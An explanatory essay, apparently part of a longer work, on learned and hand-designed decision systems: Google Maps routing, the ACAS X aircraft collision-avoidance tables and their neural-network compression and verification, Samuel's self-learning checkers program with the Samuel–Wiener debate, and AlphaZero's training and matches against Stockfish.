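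After Google deployed the neural network, the number of badly wrong arrival times in Sydney fell by more than 40% compared with the previous system. Typical error improved less. In New York, during one week of January 2021, adding up current travel times gave an error of about 130 seconds per trip, compared with 119 for the neural network. A simpler network that ignored how the road segments connect reached 120, so most of the gain came from learning from past trips. Google kept simpler models for less-used roads.

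In a second project, researchers estimated which roads people prefer. Google's engineers had been adding penalties by hand for things drivers dislike, such as U-turns and unpaved roads. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) worked backwards from 110 million recorded trips to find road scores that would make those trips the best choices. Their largest model, with 360 million parameters, started from the hand-made penalties, and training adjusted the scores of individual roads so that the routes matched more of the trips.

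For car journeys worldwide, the share of test trips the system matched exactly rose from about 43% to 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24.1%. Training also corrected some errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map data marked a good road as private because of a gate that was never closed, so the search had been sending people on a long, narrow detour. The model learned from the trips to favour the gated road.

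Google's engineers used the trained model to calculate a weight for every road once, stored the results, prepared contraction hierarchies from them and still ran an ordinary graph search for each request. A network that chose every turn itself would have had to run at each step of each journey, which Barnes and colleagues considered impractical. People can still read the search and prove that it finds the route with the lowest total weight, but it is much harder for them to explain why one road among millions has the weight it does.

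A model trained on recorded trips may also learn a navigation service's past recommendations as if they were drivers' preferences. The Google trips came from people who were using its navigation at the time, and Zhao and colleagues write that over 95% of such users follow the top recommendation, so the trips partly record where the service sent them. To avoid this problem, Zhao and colleagues propose that people state a preference explicitly, for example the least congestion on any route that takes no more than 1.2 times the minimum time and distance. Training then finds costs that produce routes matching that preference, using recorded trips only to predict facts such as travel time.

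Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps this division between search and learning. *DSETA* (2026) describes a two-week test of a learned travel-time predictor on the Chinese ride-hailing platform DiDi in April and May 2025, in which the predictor handled a random share of requests in three cities. *SCASRec* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Amap, describes a model that decides which routes to show and in what order. Classical search methods still supply the candidates. The trained model ranks them and decides when to end the list, which fixed rules used to do, for example by dropping any route with nearly the same arrival time as another. It learned when to stop from past journeys, with a reward for ending the list right after the route the driver took. The paper reports that a navigation app has fully deployed the model.

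Google also added Gemini, its family of large language models, to Google Maps in November 2025 (Liedtke, 2025, *Google Maps, now brought to you with an AI conversational companion*). Drivers can ask aloud for places along their route or for a free charger, and Google extended this to walkers and cyclists in January 2026 (*Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling*, 2026). In March 2026, Daniel's *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* announced a three-dimensional view for drivers in the United States, for which Gemini models analyse street-level and aerial photographs to identify landmarks and medians. The update also made spoken directions more natural, such as "Go past this exit and take the next one for Illinois 43 South".

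Daniel, a Google vice-president, writes that the service takes in over 5 million traffic updates a second and now explains the trade-offs between routes, such as paying a toll for a faster road. She says Gemini helps answer questions and draw the view, but does not say that it chooses the route.

### Whether route search counts as AI

People disagree about whether the search itself is artificial intelligence. In a book for general readers on the nature and future of AI, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden counts satnavs among the everyday devices that use AI techniques (Boden, 2016). Many textbooks and courses take the same view. *Goal-based agents*, a page from a University of Oxford online course, calls search and planning subfields of AI and gives the example of a vehicle looking for a path between road junctions. It contrasts this with a robot vacuum cleaner whose simple movements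 eventually clean a room, although its program does not represent a clean room as a goal.

This view has some historical support. Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute published A* in 1968, after working on route-finding for Shakey, an early mobile robot. Dijkstra, however, devised his algorithm to show what a new computer could do, and did not present it as a theory of intelligence.

Others reserve the term "artificial intelligence" for systems that learn. By that standard, Dijkstra's algorithm is ordinary software. It follows the same four steps for every journey, and the route changes only when the endpoints or the weights assigned to the roads change. Supporters of this narrower use can also point out that some internet routers use Dijkstra's algorithm to choose paths for data, and few people would call a router artificially intelligent. But the narrower use would also exclude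 early chess programs that relied on search and human-written rules, though researchers have called such programs AI since the 1950s.

The two sides can agree on how a navigator works and still classify it differently, because they use different criteria. Boden classifies it by its technique, which works out a series of actions that leads to a goal. The narrower classification depends on whether people wrote the procedure or training produced it. EU law uses a third test, whether a system infers how to produce its output, and lawyers could argue over whether route search meets it. For Google Maps as a whole, the choice of classification matters less than it did for older navigators, because even the narrower one covers the models that predict travel times and the route weights learned from drivers' trips.

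## Aircraft collision avoidance, where engineers set the costs and a computer derives the rules

Large airliners carry a system that warns the pilots when another aircraft comes too close and, if necessary, tells them to climb or descend. Engineers wrote the rules of the current system, TCAS II, by hand. For its successor, ACAS X, they described how aircraft move and how bad each outcome would be, and a computer worked out the best advice for every situation. This advice is stored before the aircraft takes off, whereas a satellite navigator starts searching for a route when the driver enters a destination. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce the stored advice using far less memory.

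### TCAS II and its hand-tuned rules

Midair collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 144 and 82 people. They persuaded the US Congress to require the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which is now compulsory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. It sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. The time the reply takes gives the distance. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe what happens next, which comes down to five steps:

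1. Estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest, assuming that both fly straight on.
2. Estimate how far apart they will be at that moment.
3. If both numbers are small, work out what a standard climb and a standard descent would achieve, assuming that the pilots respond after five seconds.
4. Choose the direction that gives more separation.
5. Choose the gentlest climb or descent that gives enough separation.

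If two aircraft are 10 kilometres apart and closing at 250 metres per second, the time in step 1 is 40 seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, their systems exchange messages so that the aircraft do not both climb or both descend. If the systems choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher identification number has to reverse its choice.

The full logic is much harder to follow than these steps. It includes rules for noisy sensors, slow pilots and several aircraft at once, and others for strengthening, weakening or reversing earlier advice. Engineers developed it over decades by running simulated encounters, studying the ones that went badly, changing the rules by hand and running the simulations again. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) is a report from Lincoln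 Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped to develop TCAS. It describes the logic as containing "heuristic rules whose justification has been lost", even though people had written every rule. When engineers tried to correct one part, the change had unexpected effects on others.

The rules also relied on pilots following TCAS's advice. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS told one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. Reversing the second crew's advice would have prevented the accident, but the TCAS logic did not allow this. Engineers later modified the logic to handle that situation. Kochenderfer and colleagues argued in 2012 that making the logic robust in general required a different design.

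TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. In some settings, more than 80% of its alerts occur during normal procedures with no risk of collision. About half the alerts recorded in the United States over several years came from aircraft deliberately flying 500 feet (about 150 metres) above or below each other in good visibility.

### A cost for every outcome

The designers of ACAS X, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, treated the problem as a Markov decision process. This is a mathematical description of a series of decisions under uncertainty, and it has four parts:

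- The states are the situations that can arise. Here, a state includes the positions and speeds of both aircraft and any advice already given.
- The actions are the choices available in each state, such as advising a climb, advising a descent or staying silent.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, depending only on the present state and the action.
- The costs state how bad each event is. A near collision has a very high cost, an alert a low one, and reversing earlier advice has a cost of its own.

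Engineers supply all four. The probabilities come from data on how aircraft fly and how pilots respond, so the model includes the possibility that a pilot ignores the advice. The computer then looks for the policy, an assignment of an action to every state, with the lowest expected total cost.

The method rests on an equation named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

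V(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s onwards. C(s, a) is the immediate cost of taking action a in that state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. Σ means adding up over all possible next states. An action's total expected cost is its immediate cost plus the average future cost, weighted by the probability of each next state. The best action is the one with the lowest total.

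Suppose that, for a single decision, a collision costs 1,000 and an alert costs 1. If a 1% risk of collision remains after an alert, the expected cost of alerting is 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 11. The expected cost of staying silent is 1,000 times the risk without an alert. At a risk of 0.5% this is 5, so silence is better, and at 5% it is 50, so the system should alert. The two options have the same expected cost at a risk of 1.1%.

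If engineers decide that unnecessary alerts are more harmful and raise the cost of an alert to 20, the total cost of alerting rises to 30 and the threshold becomes 3%. Both thresholds follow from the costs, and nobody wrote them. In TCAS, an engineer who wanted fewer alerts had to find the numbers that controlled them and change each one. In this example, changing one cost moves the threshold, and in a full model it would move the thresholds in millions of states.

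### Working backwards from the collision

The equation defines the cost of each state in terms of the states that follow it, so the computer starts at the moment when the aircraft would meet, where the cost is known to be 1,000 if they collide and 0 if they miss. The computer uses these costs to calculate the cost and best action for every state one step earlier, then uses those results for the step before that. This procedure is called dynamic programming.

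One step earlier in the example, the system can alert at once or wait. At the next step, the aircraft is equally likely to be in a dangerous state, with a 5% risk, or a nearly harmless one, with a 0.1% risk. The dangerous state has a cost of 11, because the best action there is to alert. The nearly harmless state has a cost of 1, because the best action there is to stay silent. The expected cost of waiting is therefore half of 11 plus half of 1, which is 6.

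An immediate alert gives the pilots more time, so this example assumes that it leaves a risk of only 0.6%. Alerting immediately costs 7, with 1 for the alert and 6 for the remaining risk. Waiting costs less, so the system should wait. If the chance of reaching the dangerous state were above 60%, waiting would cost more than 7, and the system should alert immediately.

The policy that the computer derived for a simplified version of ACAS X included a similar delay. When the other aircraft is at nearly the same altitude, waiting briefly can show which of the two will end up higher, which helps the system avoid giving advice it would later have to reverse. The delay surprised many people who had worked for years on TCAS, which has no such delay.

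The simplified policy also gave no alert when a possible collision was less than five seconds away, because the engineers had assumed in their model that pilots always take exactly five seconds to respond. Under that assumption, a late alert had a cost and could do no good. In reality, some pilots respond faster, and the model used for ACAS X itself includes a wide range of response times.

The full problem can have as many as 10 million states. The possible paths through them outnumber the particles in the universe, but dynamic programming doesn't have to list the paths because it calculates each state's cost only once. In 2012, the calculation took about 10 minutes on one thread of a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

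In flight, the system looks up entries in this table once a second. Its sensors are imperfect, so it assigns a probability to each state the aircraft might be in and uses those probabilities to average the costs. If there is a 70% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 30% chance that it is 5%, staying silent has an average cost of 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5. The cost of alerting is 11 in either state, so the system should alert, even though silence has the lower cost in the more likely state.

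Someone who has the table can look up the advice for any exact state, but the entry does not give a reason. The advice is derived from the costs and probabilities through millions of small calculations that nobody could follow by hand. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand the new logic directly, and that the safety community would need confidence in the methods that generated it.

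### Tests against TCAS

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared a prototype of ACAS X with TCAS in 2012, before the prototype's first flight test. They counted alerts by replaying radar recordings of over 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Near collisions are too rare for such recordings to give a reliable estimate of their risk, so engineers estimate it using large numbers of artificial encounters generated from a statistical model of US airspace.

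The prototype reduced the risk of collision by 47% and the overall number of alerts by 40%. It issued far fewer alerts in two common situations but more in another.

| Situation | TCAS alerts | ACAS X alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft 500 feet apart vertically, both level | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, level or levelling off | 2,023 | 444 |
| Approaches and departures on parallel runways | 7,580 | 10,363 |

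The third row results from an omission in the model. Its builders had not included parallel approaches, in which two aircraft fly side by side towards neighbouring runways, because these pose little risk unless someone makes a mistake. The computer therefore treated such aircraft as a possible conflict.

People also had more influence on the result than the equation shows. The computer derived the thresholds, but a team of experts examined the prototype's behaviour, had what they disliked modified and ran the tests again. They did this six times, until they found the system's advice acceptable. The results come from the organisation that developed the system and depend on how well its simulated encounters represent real ones.

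### Certification and use in 2026

The ACAS X family now includes ACAS Xa for large aircraft, ACAS Xr for helicopters and ACAS Xu for uncrewed aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an equipment standard for ACAS Xa in February 2020 and stopped accepting applications to certify new TCAS II designs in March 2022. Europe changed its rules in March 2025. According to Aviacionline's *Nuevos sistemas ACAS Xa aprobados para el espacio aéreo europeo*, aircraft that can carry more than 19 passengers or weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off must have either ACAS Xa or the latest version of TCAS II.

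Accounts differ on whether airlines are using ACAS Xa. Undated FAA slides, written after the agency stopped taking TCAS II applications, state that it had granted no certifications for the system. The International Federation of Airworthiness says the system is already in use and is replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their electronics.

In January 2025, a regional jet and a military helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, and the accident brought ACAS X to the attention of Congress. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports a simulation in which a prototype of ACAS Xr would have warned the helicopter's crew about the jet 73 seconds before the collision. But neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa, as designed, would have told the jet's pilots to climb or descend. Both withhold such instructions close to the ground because of a limit set by people, which overrides any advice in the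 table.

A bill in the House of Representatives would require the FAA to study whether it can lower that limit, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *ALERT Act Section-by-Section*. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* that the House and Senate still had competing safety bills in late July 2026, and that accident investigators were pressing them to agree on one.

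New FAA equipment standards took effect on 26 February 2026. They cover radar functions designed to support ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, according to the head of the company Reliable Robotics, quoted in Unmanned Airspace. Under an FAA contract, the company has finished testing a system built on ACAS X in flights around a Californian airport (see AVweb's *Reliable Robotics Completes Detect-And-Avoid Flight Testing*).

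### A network that imitates the table

ACAS Xu can advise turns as well as climbs and descents, which makes its tables much larger. The table for turns covers 120 million combinations of distance, angles, speeds, time and previous advice. For each combination, it holds scores for five actions: a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and no turn. The original table was hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers thinned it to just over 2 gigabytes, but older aircraft electronics need a table smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive.

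In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. The network had about 600,000 parameters and took up 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth the size of the thinned table. It was trained to match the table, and its training did not measure whether aircraft collided.

Squared error alone was a poor objective for this purpose. For example, the table might score a left turn at 10 and a right turn at 9, so it recommends turning left. A network that outputs 9.2 and 9.7 recommends the wrong turn, even though its errors are smaller than those of a network that outputs 12 and 7 and recommends the right one. The researchers therefore added an extra penalty for scoring the best action too low or any other action too high. With the new objective, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turning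 advice, up from 72–74% with ordinary squared error. Its advice differed from the table's in about 2% of all the states in the table.

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had fewer near collisions than the table it imitated, about 1.3 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.5. The researchers attribute this to the table using the nearest stored state when a real situation falls between two entries, while the network's output changes smoothly between them. However, the network took 50 times as long to run, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. The system loads whichever applies. The first set of small networks had more near collisions than the table. After the researchers changed the training data, the final set had slightly fewer near collisions than the table and gave fewer alerts,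 but it reversed its advice more often, in 3.1% of encounters compared with 2.7%.

### Proofs about a single answer

Simulations can test millions of situations, but a network accepts any distance, angle or speed within its range, so it could still give a dangerous answer at a point between two tested ones. Ruling this out requires a proof that covers every possible input, like the one the seL4 team produced for its hand-written kernel. But no programmer chose the network's parameters to express reasoning that a proof could follow, so the proof has to work directly on the network's arithmetic.

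The difficulty comes from the step that replaces negative results with zero, because it splits the proof into cases. A tiny network might take a number x, replace it with zero if it is negative, do the same to −x, and add the two results. To prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many values of x between −1 and 1, it is enough to check two cases. The output is x when x is positive or zero and −x when x is negative, and in both cases it is at most 1.

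Each of the small ACAS Xu networks replaces negative results with zero in 300 places, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids checking most of them. The program looks for an input that would break the property to be proved. It treats the network as a set of equations and at first allows some of the replacements to be wrong. It then corrects them one at a time and splits the problem into two cases only when repeated corrections fail. It also narrows each number's possible range as it goes, which often shows that a replacement can go only one way. After splitting on about 10% of the places, the program could often settle all the rest. It ends with either an input that breaks the property or a proof that none exists.

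Katz and colleagues used the program to prove several kinds of property of the 45 networks:

- The networks do not advise unnecessary turns.
- Regions in which they should give the same advice contain no inconsistent alerts.
- They do not advise strong turns when the aircraft will take a long time to reach the same altitude.

One property requires a network to advise a turn if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The program used rounded arithmetic to save time, so its results were slightly less certain than a mathematical proof.

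Each property covers a single answer to a single input, but a flight involves a long series of answers, each of which changes the next input. If a network advises a strong left turn, the aircraft turns three degrees in the next second, and the system then loads a different network because the previous advice has changed. If that network advises a strong right turn, the aircraft returns to its original heading. Both answers satisfy the property that the network must advise a turn when another aircraft is directly ahead, but alternating between them could take the aircraft straight into a collision. To prove that the flight is safe, the proof must include a model of how the aircraft moves and follow it together with the networks from the first alert to the end of the encounter.

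### Collisions that the networks cause

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove this. Like dynamic programming, their method works backwards from the collision. They divided all the near collisions, in which two aircraft at the same altitude are less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier and checked whether the networks would have given the advice that led there. It repeated this, second by second, until no earlier position was possible or the aircraft were more than 18 kilometres apart, where the system does not yet operate. In the second case, it had found a complete flight that ended in a near collision. To keep the number of checks finite, the program rounded every position, speed and angle before passing it to a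 network.

The researchers made the task as easy as they could for the networks. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. The program still found a near collision, usually within a minute. When they replayed such flights with the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft again came too close.

In one case, the networks advised a slow aircraft to turn as soon as a fast one came within range, but the slow aircraft could not get out of the way in time. Starting the alerts at a greater distance might solve this. In a second, more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the networks' advice turned it back into danger. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the other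 aircraft was directly behind, and the angle to it jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. The two angles mean the same direction, but the network receives them as numbers at opposite ends of its input range.

Bak and Tran proved the rounded version safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h). At slightly lower speeds, near collisions appeared again.

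Random testing would have missed many of these cases. The researchers also simulated 150 million encounters between aircraft that stayed at the same altitude, and found about 17 near collisions in every 1.5 million. In another 150 million encounters, the aircraft started at different altitudes, and only about seven ended in a near collision. Neither set of simulations produced the more extreme combinations of speeds that the backwards search had found.

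These findings are consistent with the earlier simulations, in which the networks did slightly better than the table. The simulations measured how often near collisions happen on average, and a system can prevent many near collisions while still causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. The networks were built from an early prototype, so the findings do not show that ACAS Xu as later standardised has the same faults.

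### A network with a list of its mistakes

A safety net combines a neural network with a small table of the situations in which the network gives the wrong advice. The program checks the table first and uses the network only if the situation is not listed. Researchers introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. A different group, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, built safety nets in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) for two simplified, openly available systems based on early versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

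Building one is straightforward because the original table has a finite number of entries. The researchers trained each network on all of them, ran it on every entry and stored the entries it got wrong. The networks only had to memorise a complete table, so it didn't matter that training on every example normally makes it impossible to tell whether a network has learned anything general.

| System | Entries where the networks are right | Size of networks | Size of error table |
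|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

The networks for turns need a list of about 7,500 exceptions, and those for climbs and descents need about 800,000. Both safety nets would fit in the 512 megabytes of memory available on a recent flight computer. A network that makes more mistakes needs a longer list, but the combined system still gives the same advice as the original table.

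That guarantee covers only the situations in the table. Real measurements fall between them, so the program rounds each one to the nearest entry, and the researchers leave proofs about the gaps to future work. Both systems are also much simpler than the real ones. The system for turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, and each of its networks covers 53,792 situations. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table covering everything in the ACAS Xu standard would have about 1.2 billion situations for each network.

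Matching the table also does not prove that the table's advice is safe. A safety net uses the table as its specification, and the engineers' costs and probabilities determine what the table contains. If the engineers assumed that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, the table would lack late alerts, and the safety net would reproduce that omission exactly.

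## Game-playing programs that learn from their own play

The computer that derived the advice for ACAS X could calculate a score for each of about 10 million states. Board games have far too many positions for that, so a program that plays them has to evaluate positions it has not encountered before. Since the 1950s, people have written programs that learn to do this by playing against themselves. The first well-known one soon played better than its author, which revived an old argument about whether a machine can do more than people put into it.

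### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked on a checkers (draughts) program in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that a computer needed only 8 or 10 hours of play to learn to beat the person who had programmed it. Following every line of play to the end would have involved about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves, so the program looked only a few moves ahead, usually at least three, and more when a capture was possible. It then scored each position it reached.

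The score was a weighted sum of several features of the position, such as which side had more pieces and which had more freedom to move (mobility). The program measured each feature, multiplied it by a weight and added the results. In an invented version with three features, the score might be 8 times the program's advantage in pieces, plus 1 times its advantage in mobility, plus 1 times its advantage in control of the centre. If the pieces are level and the program is 3 ahead on mobility and 2 behind in the centre, the score is 0 + 3 − 2 = 1.

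The program had to account for the opponent's replies when choosing a move, so it could not just aim for the position with the highest score. Suppose the opponent can answer one move with replies that lead to scores of 9 or −4, and another with replies that lead to 3 or 2. An opponent who plays well will choose the reply with the lowest score, so the first move is worth −4 and the second is worth 2, and the program picks the second. Programmers call this method minimax, a term that also appears in EU guidance on what counts as AI.

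Samuel tried two ways of learning. In the first, the program saved positions from its games on magnetic tape, together with the scores it had worked out by looking ahead. When a three-move search ended at a saved position, the stored score already took in three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice. He also had to give it what he called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, almost every move still leaves a win available, so the program could keep moving forever without winning. Samuel made it reduce the size of each score slightly for every move it looked ahead, so that it chose the quicker win.

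In the second method, the program adjusted its own weights. On each turn, it compared the score it had given its previous position with the score it got by looking ahead from the current one. The later score drew on more of the game, so Samuel treated it as the better estimate. If the position that scored 1 in the example leads to a score of 6, the first score was probably too low. Mobility had raised that score and the centre had lowered it, so mobility should get more weight and the centre less. Doubling the weight for mobility would raise the first score to 4.

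The real program set its weights more cautiously, using a running record of how often each feature had pointed in the right direction. It also played as two opponents, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same ones for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha failed three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. It made this large change because small changes can lead to weights that no further small change improves, even though much better ones exist.

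Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It regularly moved the least useful one to the end of a reserve list and tried another. During a test of 28 games, it replaced 29 features. The program could not invent new features, and Samuel wrote that he knew of no satisfactory way to make it do so.

Samuel also fixed one weight himself, so that the program always counted having more pieces than its opponent as good. He noted that if someone reversed the sign of that weight, the program would play give-away checkers, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and would get better at it by learning.

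Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a single game against a human player, Robert Nealey, in a publicised match in 1962. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people exaggerated this win over the years, which helped create a false impression that checkers was solved. In a 1967 follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described a better scoring method but acknowledged that the program still could not outplay masters.

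### Whether a program can exceed its makers

In 1843, the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. If the objection meant that machines can never surprise people, he wrote, it was false, because machines often surprised him. Usually he had not calculated enough to know what to expect of them, or had calculated carelessly. He blamed the objection on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He thought the objection was even stranger when applied to learning machines, whose teachers would often not know what went on inside them. He expected such a machine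 to pick up something like human fallibility without special coaching. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) uses this point to distinguish his proposal from programs scripted to fool people.

Samuel's program gave both sides a real case to argue about. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded and named cybernetics, the study of control and communication, discussed it in a lecture that the journal *Science* published the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. He pointed out that learning programs beat their authors at checkers. Although people had fixed the list of features, those who played against the programs found originality in their tactics and in how they weighted their strategy. He wrote that people could probably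 work out any machine's behaviour eventually, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task, when it was too late to prevent harm.

Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces part of the letter, in which he insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from rare malfunctions. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes more of the "nothing comes out" sentence, in which Samuel named Wiener as the person he was contradicting.

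Much of what the two men wrote is compatible. Samuel's program worked out its weights by following instructions he had written, so in that sense everything it produced came from what he had put in. Yet he could not have written down those weights himself, and he lost to the program that used them. Similarly, someone can write every line of the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture without knowing whether it will ever stop. An essay in Creative Computing (1977) made both points. It attributed a computer's ability to learn to its program, but warned readers not to conclude that the computer can be no more intelligent than its programmer, or that the programmer can predict what it will do.

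Whether Lovelace's sentence is true depends on what "know how" covers. Samuel knew how to order a machine to adjust its weights, but not how to order it to play checkers as well as it eventually did.

Samuel and Wiener disagreed mainly about control. Samuel thought that people had a reason not to fear a machine because its aims come from them. His give-away example supports him, since the program could change almost everything about how it played but not what it was trying to do. Wiener thought this gave too little protection, because people can state an aim badly and a fast machine can act on it before anyone notices. Samuel's paper contains a harmless example of unexpected behavior. In early experiments, he compared new scores with old ones that the program had calculated before its latest change of weights, and the weights began to swing back and forth. He had not foreseen this, but he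 could stop the program, find the cause and fix it, because the games had no consequences outside the experiment.

Neither Samuel nor Wiener conceded. In *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Samuel called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, in draft comments on an older paper of Wiener's, he described Wiener's later fears as almost paranoid and largely unjustified. Yet he endorsed Wiener's statement in that older paper that machines threaten people only by embodying human "stupidities and shortcomings". By 1960 Wiener had a quite similar worry, but he concluded that people should be much more careful about what they asked a computer to do, while Samuel concluded that they should blame themselves and not the computer.

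Wiener had the better argument on the narrow question of control, because Robodebt's program did exactly what people had programmed it to do and this did not protect anyone.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Samuel had considered another approach, in which a randomly connected network would learn from rewards and punishments. He thought it might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but the networks that people could build in 1959 were much too small. Researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind took this approach almost sixty years later. *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go Through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which learned three board games without human games or human advice on strategy.

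AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs. One is a set of suggestions, a percentage for each legal move. The other is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Give the network random parameters, so that its suggestions and estimates are worthless.
2. Play a game in which the same network chooses the moves for both sides, using a search before each move.
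3. When the game ends, use the rules to record a win, a draw or a loss.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the suggestions come closer to the moves that the search preferred, and the estimates come closer to the results of the games.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved network.

The search in step 2 visits possible future positions one at a time. On each visit, it starts from the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. The network estimates the result from there, and the program adds this estimate to the running average for every move along the way. To decide which move is promising, the program calculates the following number for each one and takes the highest:

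average result so far + suggestion × √(all visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The first part favours moves that have gone well. The second part favours moves that the network suggests and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate. (The full formula also multiplies the second part by a number that people chose.)

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. After 25 visits, the search has tried A 20 times with an average result of 0.1, and B five times with an average of 0.3. For A, the formula gives 0.1 + 0.8 × 5 ÷ 21, or about 0.29. For B, it gives 0.3 + 0.2 × 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.47. The next visit therefore goes to B, although the network gave A the higher probability. During training, the search made 800 visits before each move. If 640 of them went to B, step 4 would train the network to give B a probability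 of 80% in that position and A 20%.

The network thus learns to produce at once what previously took the search hundreds of visits. The next search starts from these better suggestions and finds better moves. The loop could not get far on suggestions alone, because a network that learned only from its own output might never correct its mistakes. The rules provide the correction by determining who won. In the first, nearly random games, one player eventually checkmates the other by chance, and the network learns to recognise positions just before the end. It can then learn from slightly earlier positions. The calculation for ACAS X also worked backwards from outcomes whose value was known, but AlphaZero visits only a tiny fraction of the possible positions and has to generalise to the rest.

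For chess, the loop ran through 44 million games in about nine hours, with some 5,000 specialised processors generating the games.

People wrote the rules of chess into AlphaZero, along with the search, the form of the network and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. They also chose settings such as the 800 visits, and decided that extremely long games should count as draws. Training produced the parameters. Nobody specified that a queen is worth more than a pawn, which opening to play or which features of a position matter, whereas Samuel had to supply all 38 features for his program.

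Training fixes how a chess program that learns from its own play evaluates positions, but the program chooses each move during the game, after searching ahead from the current position. Its developers defined the goal by assigning a number to a win, a draw or a loss, which is very close to what people mean by playing chess well. Someone with the program's parameters could repeat the arithmetic behind a move, but could not tell from reading them what the move will be or why it is good.

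### The matches against Stockfish

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against Stockfish, a free chess program that was among the strongest in the world. At the time, Stockfish used a form of minimax search and a scoring formula that people had designed and tuned by hand. DeepMind announced results in December 2017 and reported a larger match in the 2018 paper.

| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
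| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's memory for stored positions | 1 gigabyte | 32 gigabytes |
| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |

In 2018, Stockfish lost a match to AlphaZero despite examining about 1,000 times as many positions per second. AlphaZero's network needs far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish's formula, but its suggestions let the search ignore most moves.

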